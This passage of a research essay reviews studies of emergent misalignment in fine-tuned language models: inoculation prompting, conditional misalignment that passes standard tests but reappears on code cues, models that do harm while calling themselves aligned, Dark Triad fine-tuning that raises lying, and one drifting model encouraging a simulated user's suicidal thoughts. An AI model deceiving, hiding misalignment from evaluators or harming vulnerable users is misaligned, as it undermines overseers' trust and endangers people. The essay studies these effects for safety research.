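Inoculation prompting uses the same logic to prevent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it when they tested the model. Models trained on insecure code still learned to write insecure code, but nearly all of the broad misalignment disappeared. On this view, the instruction explains the bad code, so the code is no longer evidence of what the Assistant is normally like.

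The content of the instruction matters. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, while a very similar one that didn't mention errors failed. The researchers also created a new association to use as an inoculation. They taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers preceded by the instruction "You are Bob." This kept the model from speaking Spanish in general about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. A similar attempt with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

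The same instruction about malice also worked on a dataset of answers expressing unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on these answers made GPT-4.1 somewhat misaligned. Tan and colleagues think that the model detects malice in the answers although they are harmless. If they are right, training is selecting on an association between odd tastes and malice that a psychologist would hardly expect to find in a survey, and a forecast from human data would have missed it.

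Inoculation may work without any inference about character. Training adjusts a model more when the model assigns the example a low probability, so an instruction that already makes the bad answer likely leaves less to learn. Tan and colleagues favour this explanation, which also accounts for an experiment in which character hardly matters. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." The model learned to use capitals but answered in English. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructions work better when they elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly, which fits both explanations.

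The explanations would make different predictions if all three programmers complied with a request for insecure code only 5 percent of the time. The example would then be surprising but give no evidence about character, so conditioning would predict no change in character, while the explanation based on surprise would predict a large adjustment to the model. A developer could test this with requests that good and bad characters are equally unlikely to grant.

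The protection also fails in ways that have little to do with character. An inoculated model can become misaligned again when a user's instructions include "You write secure code", which is the opposite of what it learned to do. A reader who inferred the author's character from the training examples would not confuse an instruction with its opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the bad data with an invented word. The bad behaviour often returned when a prompt negated the instruction or replaced the word with English synonyms, and whether it returned depended more on the word itself than on its meaning. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring back more of the behaviour when their activations are closer to those from the original inoculation.

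### Why doesn't the model switch completely?

If training worked by strict conditioning, thousands of examples would make the model nearly certain which persona produced them. Suppose the malicious programmer started out a billion times less likely than the careless one, and each example was three times as likely to come from the malicious one. After 24 examples, malice would be about 280 times more likely than carelessness. Insecure-code datasets contain 6,000 examples, yet most models fine-tuned on them still answer most questions acceptably.

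| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% (selected questions), 6% (48 questions) | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | 4.7% | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful advice | 27.7% | Nadaf |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Worst mathematics answers | Over 60% | Villegas-Suarez and colleagues |

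The studies use different questions and judges, so small differences between the rows mean little. But in the three-programmer calculation, the probability of malice reaches 20 percent after about three quarters of one training example. If malicious characters always gave misaligned answers, 6,000 examples moved GPT-4o less than one example should have under that calculation.

Part of the gap is easy to explain, because a malicious programmer who wants to go unnoticed would answer most questions politely. A model that switched completely to that character might therefore give misaligned answers only 20 percent of the time. The question is also evidence about who is likely to answer it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies across questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predict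 how aligned its answer will be afterwards.

Training's small steps don't explain how quickly developers can reverse the effect, although they might also give each example only a fraction of its full weight as evidence. In the example, an honest programmer writes secure code 99 percent of the time and a malicious one 40 percent of the time. Canceling 6,000 insecure examples would take about 27,000 secure ones, even if every example counted for less, because reducing all the weights equally doesn't change the balance between them. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 secure examples to bring GPT-4o's misalignment close to zero. The latest examples seem to count for much more in fine-tuning, whereas under Bayes' rule the order of the evidence doesn't matter.

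Such repairs may hide the misalignment rather than remove it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

The same thing happened when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations from the start. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Another dataset mixed harmless recipes with fish recipes that contained poison. The model trained on it gave misaligned answers to 8.7 percent of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to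 none from a user bored on a road trip.

Conditioning can explain why mixed data have this effect. A fourth character could be malicious about code and decent about everything else. Insecure code alone cannot distinguish this character from one who is malicious about everything, so the model favors whichever was more common in its training text. Every decent conversation in a mixed dataset is evidence against the thoroughly malicious character, and after enough of them the fourth character becomes more probable, even if such people are very rare.

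This preserves the idea that training selects among personas, but it makes human data less useful for forecasting. Surveys describe common combinations of traits, while a mixed dataset can select a combination that almost nobody has, and real training data are nearly always mixed. The relevant correlations would be across persons-in-context, where the contexts include fishing and Python formatting, and no survey measures how people's malice varies with formatting.

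The partial switch is a smaller problem for the population argument, because the formula from the first section (change in lying = slope × change in cheating) works for any amount of selection, as long as training only selects among personas.

### The training method changes what spreads

If training is strict conditioning, its outcome depends only on the starting model and the examples. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, kept both the same and changed the training method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, while LoRA leaves them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. After training on the same insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 3.4 percent misaligned answers with LoRA and 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning. The researchers repeated the comparison with several random seeds, and the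 rate with full fine-tuning stayed near zero each time.

Rank made a difference as well.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

If the formula applied with a fixed slope, general misalignment would rise in proportion to insecure code. Instead, the ratio between the two falls from about 7 at rank 1 to about 0.2 at rank 64. The insecure-code rates are noisy, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the two columns clearly do not rise together.

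Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small update can't store detailed knowledge of how to write insecure code, so it strengthens a malicious persona that already tends to write such code. With a larger update, they suggest, the model has room to learn the narrow skill without strengthening the persona. The activations support this, since low-rank training moved the model towards the misaligned persona and full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. On this account, selecting a persona is one of several solutions that training can find, and a forecast from trait correlations applies only when training selects a persona.

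But full fine-tuning doesn't always avoid the persona. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice, about 22 percent of its answers were misaligned. Steering a model away from the persona direction during this kind of training raised misalignment from about 24 to about 50 percent. The model may have compensated by learning to push harder in the misaligned direction, though the researchers think the persona is only part of a more widely distributed solution.

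### Do the personas themselves change?

Pure selection, or strict conditioning, would change how often each persona appears but leave the personas as they were. Marks and colleagues, whose model inspired much of this research, consider that account "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. One reason is an experiment in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message. The message promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and stopped just before the result. The model completed it with the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. The base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Learning who the Assistant is should not change predictions about a user's coin, so post-training must have changed more than the choice of persona. Marks and colleagues suggest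 that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes.

Exploratory measurements on open-weight models also suggest that training both changes all personas together and selects among them. Narrow fine-tuning moves the internal directions for many different roles, and most of that movement is a single shift shared by all of them. This resembles a change to every persona, but the shared shift also appears in models that stay aligned, so it may be a side effect of any narrow fine-tuning. The Assistant and the model's default voice often move further than other roles, and misalignment is higher in models where they do. This looks more like selection of a new default character.

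Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested the personas more directly by asking four models to play 100 fixed characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, the share of its answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19 percent to 73 percent. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. These results suggest that fine-tuning did more than change which character the Assistant is, since that change alone should not affect how a model answers when told to play a particular character.

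Fine-tuning on secure code caused much of the same damage, raising GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48 percent. Even harmless training therefore changes the personas, which is a bigger problem for the population argument than if only training on bad conduct did so. The models could still follow instructions. GPT-4o made no errors in 300 trials of a task that required it to look up a number in a table and reply in the same format.

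These results suggest a way to measure how much of a change is selection. Any change in a model's average rate of lying is the sum of two parts:

change in lying = Σ (change in persona's probability × its lying before training) + Σ (persona's probability after training × change in its lying).

The first sum measures selection among personas, which between-person data can help to forecast. The second sum measures change within personas, and Molenaar's objection applies fully to it. A developer could estimate the second sum by having the model play the same characters before and after training and counting their lies. Costa and Vicente's experiment is similar but measured moral opinions. It shows that the second sum can be large for questionnaire answers, but not how large it is for lying.

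## Do human trait correlations predict what spreads in a fine-tuned model?

If human correlations reliably predicted the side effects of training, a developer could use them without knowing whether training selects personas or changes them. Researchers could test whether they do by measuring how traits correlate in people, training a model to strengthen one of those traits, and recording how the others change. Nobody has yet done all of this rigorously. The closest attempts used three traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad.

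### The Dark Triad in people

Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for strategic gain. Narcissism combines grandiosity with a sense of entitlement, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsive antisocial behaviour. People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. Many psychologists explain this by a common core, a tendency to pursue one's own interests while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others. If models had the same core, training that strengthened one trait should also strengthen the other two.

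In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) began by studying 318 people recruited online. The participants completed an empathy questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, which has nine items each for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They also judged moral dilemmas and played games that measured risk-taking and deception. Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated more strongly with each other than either did with narcissism.

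The researchers then used regressions to predict each trait from the other measures. In people left out of the fitting, the regressions explained 54 percent of the variance in psychopathy and 26 percent in Machiavellianism. For narcissism, the predictions were slightly worse than giving everyone the average score. The human data are therefore a weak standard for judging whether a model behaves like a narcissist.

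### Training models on questionnaire answers

Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on answers to other personality questionnaires. In one training example, the model strongly agrees with the statement "It is wise to flatter important people". The Machiavellian dataset had 36 items, the narcissistic one 40 and the psychopathic one up to 64, and a "dark" dataset combined all three. Four more datasets contained the opposite answers. The researchers trained each model on each of the eight datasets, which produced 56 fine-tuned models, and gave each of these the Short Dark Triad five times. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

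| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

The effects of training on one trait clearly spread to the others. Training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy by 1.70 points and narcissism by 0.95. The models trained on the opposite answers averaged only 1.89 over the whole questionnaire.

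The spread was not very specific, however. All the dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism and rose most in psychopathy, whichever trait they were trained on. Training on narcissism raised psychopathy (by 1.20) more than it raised narcissism (by 1.04).

Lulla and colleagues judged the resemblance to people by looking for similar patterns. They did not calculate how well the human correlations predicted the spread, but the table allows a rough check. If training only selects among personas, the slope formula from the first section applies in both directions, from Machiavellianism to psychopathy and back. Multiplying the two slopes cancels the standard deviations and leaves the square of the correlation:

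(1.70 / 1.49) × (1.23 / 1.42) = 0.99, so the correlation is about 0.99.

The same calculation gives 0.81 for Machiavellianism and narcissism, and 0.80 for psychopathy and narcissism. Machiavellianism and psychopathy are the most closely correlated pair, as they are in people, although with only three pairs a random guess would be right a third of the time. The correlations are higher than in people. If Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated at 0.99 in people, psychologists would have no reason to treat them as separate traits. A developer using human correlations would have predicted the direction of every change but underestimated how much the traits moved together. These figures are averages over seven models that reacted very differently, so the exact values are unreliable.

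### Empathy, dilemmas and lies

The fine-tuned models also changed on measures other than the Dark Triad. People higher in any of the three dark traits tended to take more pleasure in others' suffering. The models answered the same questions, on which a lower score means more pleasure. Their average score fell from 4.64 before fine-tuning to 2.39 after Machiavellian training, 2.89 after psychopathic training and 3.17 after narcissistic training. The models' reported ability to recognize other people's feelings did not fall, and in the narcissistic versions it rose from 3.62 to 4.16. Narcissistic people also reported being better than average at this.

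The match was looser for moral dilemmas. In half of them, a harmful act would serve a greater good, and in the other half it would be wrong on any common moral view. In people, Machiavellianism was associated mainly with accepting harm for a greater good. Machiavellian training raised the models' acceptance of such harm from 50 to 71 percent, but it had a larger effect on acceptance of unjustifiable harm, which rose from 22 to 54 percent. Psychopathic training had nearly the same effects, although the regression for human psychopathy used neither kind of dilemma. (A regression can leave out a measure because other measures carry the same information, so this does not prove that the dilemmas and psychopathy are unrelated in people.)

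In the deception game, a player who knows what each option pays sends a message to someone who doesn't. When lying was profitable, the original models lied in an average of 1.03 of three rounds. That average rose to 1.43 after Machiavellian training, 1.53 after psychopathic training and 1.62 after narcissistic training. The researchers point out that lying also predicted narcissism in people, but that result comes from the regression whose predictions were less accurate than guessing the average.

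### How much of the spread is real?

Random answering could explain some of these changes. A model that chose at random would accept unjustifiable harm in 50 percent of dilemmas and lie in 1.5 of three rounds on average. The dark versions came close to both figures, accepting harm in 40 to 54 percent of dilemmas and lying in 1.43 to 1.62 rounds. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning made the models worse at following instructions. But random answers average 3 on the questionnaires, so they cannot explain a Machiavellianism score of 4.22, or the low scores after training on the opposite answers.

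The training questionnaires share no items with the Short Dark Triad, but they overlap with one another. The Machiavellian and psychopathic datasets both include answers in favour of telling people what they want to hear, and the narcissistic one includes an item about finding it easy to manipulate people. A model trained to be psychopathic was therefore also trained on some Machiavellian answers. The Machiavellian dataset also includes answers in favour of lying and cheating, so more lying in the deception game is close to what the model was trained on.

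The researchers also added a system prompt to the training data instructing the models to emulate behaviour associated with specific traits, which encouraged them to generalize. Every training answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", and even harmless fine-tuning can make a model's answers more extreme, as Costa and Vicente found with secure code. Training some models to give equally emphatic answers to a questionnaire about an unrelated topic, such as food or travel, would have shown how much the format and the system prompt contribute on their own.

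### Does exploitation spread without deception?

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed a model's activations without fine-tuning it. They had Llama 3.3 70B respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one, and found the three features that best separated the two sets of responses. The features were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

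Strengthening all three features raised the model's score on the Short Dark Triad from 2.56 to 3.31. On 12 short scenarios about what it would do, its average rose from 1.38 to 2.15 out of 5. For example, it became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to take credit for a team's work (both from 2 to 4). Its callousness roughly doubled, while its reported ability to understand feelings fell only from 3.92 to 3.50.

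The model's answers to two scenarios about deception did not change. It still gave the lowest possible rating for its willingness to let a colleague take the blame for its mistake and to hide a car's defect from a buyer. Its choices in a deception game also stayed the same. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate pathways, and suggest that safety training may have protected the model specifically against lying. If so, a developer who knew that exploitative people lie more would wrongly predict that making a model more exploitative also makes it lie more.

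The game is poor evidence for this conclusion because the model's choices did not change even when a prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian. Further checks suggested that it recommended option B by default, whatever the payoffs. The scenarios are more informative because steering did not change the model's answers to the two about deception, even though those answers could change. With the Machiavellian prompt, the 12 scenarios averaged 4.83 out of 5, or 58 points out of 60, so neither deception scenario can have scored below 3.

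The separation also depends on how the researchers classified the scenarios. Steering made the model more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue (from 2 to 3.6), which they counted as exploitation. In a moral dilemma, it also made the model accept hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both acts deceive someone, so the evidence that exploitation can spread without deception comes from only two scenarios in one model.

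Berg and Lulla ran only five trials in each condition and report an effect of 10.62 standard deviations on the scenarios. This figure is so large because the same model gave nearly the same answers each time. The actual change was 0.77 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and the trials don't measure how much other models would differ.

The researchers also searched the model for features with labels such as "narcissistic". Strengthening these features raised the questionnaire score to 2.96 but did not make the model's choices in the scenarios any darker. A study that measures spread only with questionnaires may therefore record a change in how a model describes itself when its conduct has not changed.

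### Do misaligned models have a consistent character?

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) studied the same gap between how models with emergent misalignment behave and how they describe themselves. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets of bad conduct, then asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one.

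Models trained on bad financial, medical or extreme-sports advice identified with the misaligned system in 96 to 100 percent of trials, while models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice identified with the aligned system every time. Yet all six gave harmful answers to most questions when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each. The rate was 87 to 93 percent for the first three models, 65 percent for the insecure-code model, 97 percent for the security model and 92 percent for the legal model.

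The models were also tested on identifying their own answer from a pair. The model trained on financial advice correctly identified 99 percent of its harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code identified only 14 percent of its harmful answers but 97 percent of its harmless ones. A larger Llama model showed the same difference between datasets, but it was smaller.

Selection could explain both patterns if some personas are openly reckless and others do harm while presenting themselves as trustworthy. But bad medical advice also looks trustworthy, and the researchers do not know which property of the data causes the difference. On a finer scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the self-ratings of the models that identified with the aligned system had also risen, from 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41. The link between doing harm and admitting it was therefore strong after some kinds of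 training and weak after others, so a single correlation from human data could not have predicted both.

In every model, the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles. Weckauff and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that the models represent the two separately.

### Stable directions and shrinking variety

A forecast made before training also assumes that training does not change how the traits relate to each other. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues compared the directions for the Big Five, the Dark Triad and traits such as evil and sycophancy before and after harmful fine-tuning. The relations between these directions hardly changed. Removing directions that separate good from bad social conduct raised misalignment above 40 percent, while strengthening them reduced it to below 3 percent. Directions taken from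 a model before harmful fine-tuning could still control misalignment afterwards.

This seems to conflict with Costa and Vicente's evidence that fine-tuning damages personas. In one large Qwen model, Costa and Vicente also found that the differences between prompted personas lay along fewer dimensions after harmful fine-tuning than in the original model or a harmless control. But both findings can be true, because a correlation between traits depends on more than the trait directions. If *u* and *v* are the directions for two traits, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the personas' positions in activation space, then

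covariance between the traits = *u*ᵀΣ*v*.

Suppose the directions for cruelty and dishonesty are at right angles. If the personas are spread evenly in all directions, the two traits are uncorrelated. If training moves all the personas onto the diagonal between the two directions, every increase in cruelty comes with an equal increase in dishonesty, and the correlation becomes 1 even though neither direction has moved. A developer who has already fine-tuned a model should therefore measure the correlations again before predicting the effect of further training.

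*PERSONA* (2026) reports that the directions for the Big Five are approximately at right angles. Under the same formula, this shows only that researchers can steer a model along one trait's direction with little effect on the others. The Big Five may still be somewhat correlated across the personas that the model simulates, as they are across people.

### Training one trait at a time

*Persona Cartography* (2026) trained small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, each to raise or lower one of the Big Five traits. This comes close to the experiment the population argument needs, because the study changed one trait at a time and measured all five. Each of the ten adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its target trait the most, but also affected the others to some extent.

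The study's method tended to reduce natural spread, which it was not meant to measure. The training instructions told the model to have a high or low level of one trait and not to vary on the other four, and the researchers chose training pairs partly to reduce correlations between traits. The remaining spread may therefore be much smaller than a developer would see after ordinary training.

Training changed even the comparison model, which had learned from instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. It altered how often the model wrongly apologized when a user challenged a correct answer, by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Researchers should subtract this kind of change before measuring spread.

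Forecasting from a broad trait can also be hard. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests. A disagreeable person might refuse more requests of any kind, or might care less about harm and so comply with more harmful ones. *Persona Cartography* defines agreeableness to include both compliance and concern for others, so a developer could not tell from human data on the overall trait which effect to expect.

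The researchers also looked for traits in the model's own behaviour. They collected 2,500 conversations with the Assistant, had the model answer a 72-item questionnaire after each one, and found four factors, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. Since the same Assistant took part in every conversation, these factors are more like within-person differences than between-person ones. The adapters that raised and lowered initiative both reduced epistemic caution. A correlation could not predict this, because it implies that opposite changes in one trait have opposite effects on another.

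*Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, an unpublished follow-up, describes a repetition of the original ten adapters. All ten moved their own trait in the right direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. *Personality in weight space*, also unpublished, covers 134 adapters for a small Qwen model, each trained on a single trait word. It compares factors found among the adapters with the Big Five, and the matches were only partial. For instance, a factor called fearful withdrawal matched emotional stability at 0.41 and extraversion at 0.34. The project shows that training on a hundred traits separately is practical, but it does not compare how training on one trait affects others with correlations in people's behaviour.

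### Training on good conduct

Most of these studies made models worse or changed traits that are neither good nor bad. In OpenAI's work on beneficial traits, which included the health experiment described earlier, Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good conduct spreads too. In the main experiment, they rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in conversations from 12 areas such as law and education, but otherwise used the same design as in the health experiment. The model trained this way did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, significantly so on 30, and did significantly worse on three.

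The rewards mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding beneficial traits improved the model on seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations did not significantly improve it on any. The model rewarded for beneficial traits also refused more often on the alignment evaluations (23.9 percent of cases, compared with 13.2 percent), but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered.

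Good traits tend to go together in people, which would have led a psychologist to predict this broad improvement. The same prediction follows, without any human data, from assuming that training moves a model along a single line from bad to good. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two assumptions because it trained all 15 traits at once. Some of the traits, such as accepting being shut down, also have no close human equivalent.

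### A test that could settle the question

To distinguish between the forecasts, researchers could choose a dozen kinds of conduct, such as cheating, lying, flattery and insults, and count individual acts of each in both people and models. They would need three tables of human correlations. Recording the same people on many occasions would provide the between-person and within-person tables. Asking one acquaintance to rate each person on every kind of conduct would provide the third, which includes the halo effect.

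The researchers should publish these tables and their forecasts before training any models. They would then train a separate copy of a model on each kind of conduct and measure how the other eleven change, which gives 132 measurements of spread. The training examples for cheating should contain no lies, and different judges should score cheating and lying. The researchers would also train a control copy on neutral text in the same format and subtract its changes from the results.

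In the earlier example of bluntness and lying, the between-person correlation was 0.5 and the within-person correlation was −0.2. Suppose acquaintances' ratings of the two traits correlate at 0.8. If training raises a model's bluntness by one standard deviation, the three tables predict that lying will change by +0.5, −0.2 and +0.8 standard deviations, respectively. If the observed change were +0.45, the between-person table would have the closest prediction for this pair. Repeating the comparison for all 132 spreads would show which table has the smallest average error.

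Predictions from the tables of human trait correlations should be tested against two forecasts that use no human data. The first assumes that all bad conduct increases or decreases by the same amount. The second comes from *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026), which attributes emergent misalignment to overlap between features inside a model. On this account, strengthening one feature also strengthens others with similar directions, whether or not the corresponding traits are correlated in people.

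| Most accurate forecast | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Between-person correlations | Training mostly selects among personas that combine traits as people do |
| Within-person correlations | Training changes the personas themselves, or the model learned mainly from people in single situations |
| Acquaintances' ratings | The personas follow people's beliefs about character |
| All bad conduct moves together | Detailed human data add nothing |
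| Overlap between features | Spread depends on how the model stores features |

The researchers should repeat the test with several models and training methods, because Drake and Eberstadt found that the method alone can change what spreads. They should also train models to show less of each kind of conduct. If raising and lowering flattery both increase lying, as with initiative and epistemic caution, none of the tables can be right about flattery and lying.

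Another check works for any table of correlations. If training only selects personas by the trained trait, multiplying the slopes from cheating to lying, lying to flattery and flattery to cheating should give the same product as multiplying the slopes in the reverse direction, because the standard deviations cancel in both. The Dark Triad averages pass, with products of 0.66 and 0.64. But they would also pass if training moved all three traits by fixed proportions, so this check can rule out selection but not confirm it.

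Collecting the human data would probably be harder than training the models, since people rarely cheat or lie in front of a researcher. With 300 people, each between-person correlation would have a standard error of up to about 0.06. That is precise enough to distinguish +0.5 from −0.2, but not from +0.55, so the researchers should choose kinds of conduct whose correlations clearly differ between the human tables.

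## Is a trained assistant still a population, or one individual?

A chat model can play hundreds of characters on request, but most users only talk to the Assistant. Developers usually fine-tune a model after post-training has made this persona the default. If the other personas no longer matter by then, the model is more like an individual than a population, and Molenaar's objection applies in full. To settle whether they still matter, researchers first have to specify what kind of variation they are measuring.

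### Three sources of variation

In a dataset of language models cheating and lying, two records may differ because one model played two personas, one persona faced two situations, or the records come from two models. Each kind of difference produces its own correlation between cheating and lying.

| What differs | Example | Closest human data |
|---|---|---|
| The persona, in one model | A model writes as Ana, then as Ben | Between-person correlations |
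| The situation, with one persona | The Assistant answers a question about tax, then one about grief | Within-person correlations |
| The model | The default Assistants of two companies | None, because the members of this population are models |

Models also generate their words partly at random, so the Assistant may answer the same question differently on two occasions. These differences belong in the second row, like a person's passing moods.

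Applying the law of total covariance twice separates the three sources:

Cov(X, Y) = covariance between models' averages + average covariance between the personas of one model + average covariance within a persona.

The three terms can have different signs. Here are two invented models with two personas each.

| | Tasks with cheating | Conversations with lies |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first persona | 10% | 50% |
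| Model A, second persona | 30% | 70% |
| Model B, first persona | 50% | 10% |
| Model B, second persona | 70% | 30% |

In both models, the persona that cheats more also lies more, so training that selects for cheating will increase lying. But Model B cheats more than Model A on average (60 versus 20 percent) and lies less (20 versus 60 percent), so a researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly predict that the training reduces lying.

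### Post-training leaves an uneven population

Post-training does not delete the other personas. Lu and colleagues had chat models play 275 roles, and most of the models that became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning were also chat models. Further training can therefore still select among personas. But post-training makes the Assistant far more probable than any other persona, so a developer needs a different correlation.

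Suppose that 99 percent of a chat model's answers come from an Assistant that never cheats or lies. The other 1 percent come from a mixture of personas who cheat on 30 percent of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and lie in 20 percent of conversations. Among these personas, as among people, lying rises by 0.5 points for each point of cheating. If training starts to favour cheating, lying will rise faster than that:

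slope ≈ (0.5 × 10² + 30 × 20) / (10² + 30²) = 650 / 1,000 = 0.65.

Most of the change comes from replacing the Assistant with the average other persona, which adds 20 points of lying for every 30 points of cheating. Selection among the other personas contributes much less, and selection is the only part a human survey describes. Even if cheating and lying were unrelated among the other personas, the slope would still be 0.60.

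An Assistant that is unusually good in most respects can get worse in many ways. Training that weakens it can therefore worsen several kinds of conduct at once, even if they are unrelated in people. This may be one reason the Dark Triad traits moved together so closely in fine-tuned models.

The Assistant may not be a single character either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that post-training never defines the Assistant coherently. On this view, the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from many descriptions of assistants.

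### How steady is the Assistant?

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's answers vary when its persona stays the same. Their study, PERSIST, covers 25 open-weight models with 1 to 685 billion parameters and more than two million responses. The models answered the 71 questions of a Big Five inventory and the Short Dark Triad in 250 different orders. They always gave their most probable answer, so none of the variation came from random sampling. But each model could see its earlier answers in the same conversation, so changing the order changed which answers came before each question.

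Larger models' answers varied less, but models with over 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in 225 of 250 orders and 3 in the rest has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. That is modest variation for one question, and much of it would average out over a long questionnaire unless many answers shifted together.

Several changes that might have made the models more consistent did not reliably do so. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the four models with over 50 billion parameters more consistent, but made the 19 smaller ones much less consistent. Reasoning before answering generally made their answers vary more, apparently because models wrote different justifications each time and reached different conclusions. Rewriting the questions to suit a language model, such as changing "Is depressed,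 blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference.

Tosato and colleagues suggest that models are unstable because they simulate many personalities at once. If so, some variation that looks like one Assistant changing is really a switch between personas. The experiment can't tell these explanations apart, because a single respondent who tries to stay consistent with earlier answers would also answer differently if the questions were reordered. The researchers also did not give people the same questions in 250 orders, so the study does not show that models are less stable than people.

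Models also answered more consistently as a Buddhist monk than as the Assistant, and less consistently as a person with schizophrenia. These differences matter because ergodicity requires every member of a population to vary in the same way.

### Drift in long conversations

Reordering a questionnaire changes the situation only slightly. Lu and colleagues tested larger changes by having three chat models talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with 100 on each topic. The researchers tracked each model's position on the Assistant axis, the internal direction that separates the Assistant from other roles.

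The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing. All three drifted far from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, regardless of which of three other models played the user. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away from it. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

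Drift can also happen without a human user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

The ergodicity objection applies again when we try to predict drift. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an Assistant that grows warmer during an emotional conversation also becomes less truthful. A survey showing that warm people are as truthful as anyone else wouldn't answer this, because it compares different people rather than tracking how two traits change together in one persona. The developer's question is like asking what happens to Ana's excuses when she copies more homework.

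Both of Molenaar's requirements fail here. The average is not constant, because the models move further from the Assistant as the conversation goes on. The dynamics differ too, since the same model drifts in one kind of conversation and not in another. The closest human data would be repeated observations of the same people during long, emotional conversations, but a model might change differently from the way people do.

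A defender of the population argument could reply that drift is itself a form of selection. An emotional message may make another persona more probable, just as a prompt does, and between-person correlations would then help predict its traits. In a result that seems to support this, Lu and colleagues report that the content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis. They infer that the model's position depends mainly on this message and much less on its previous position.

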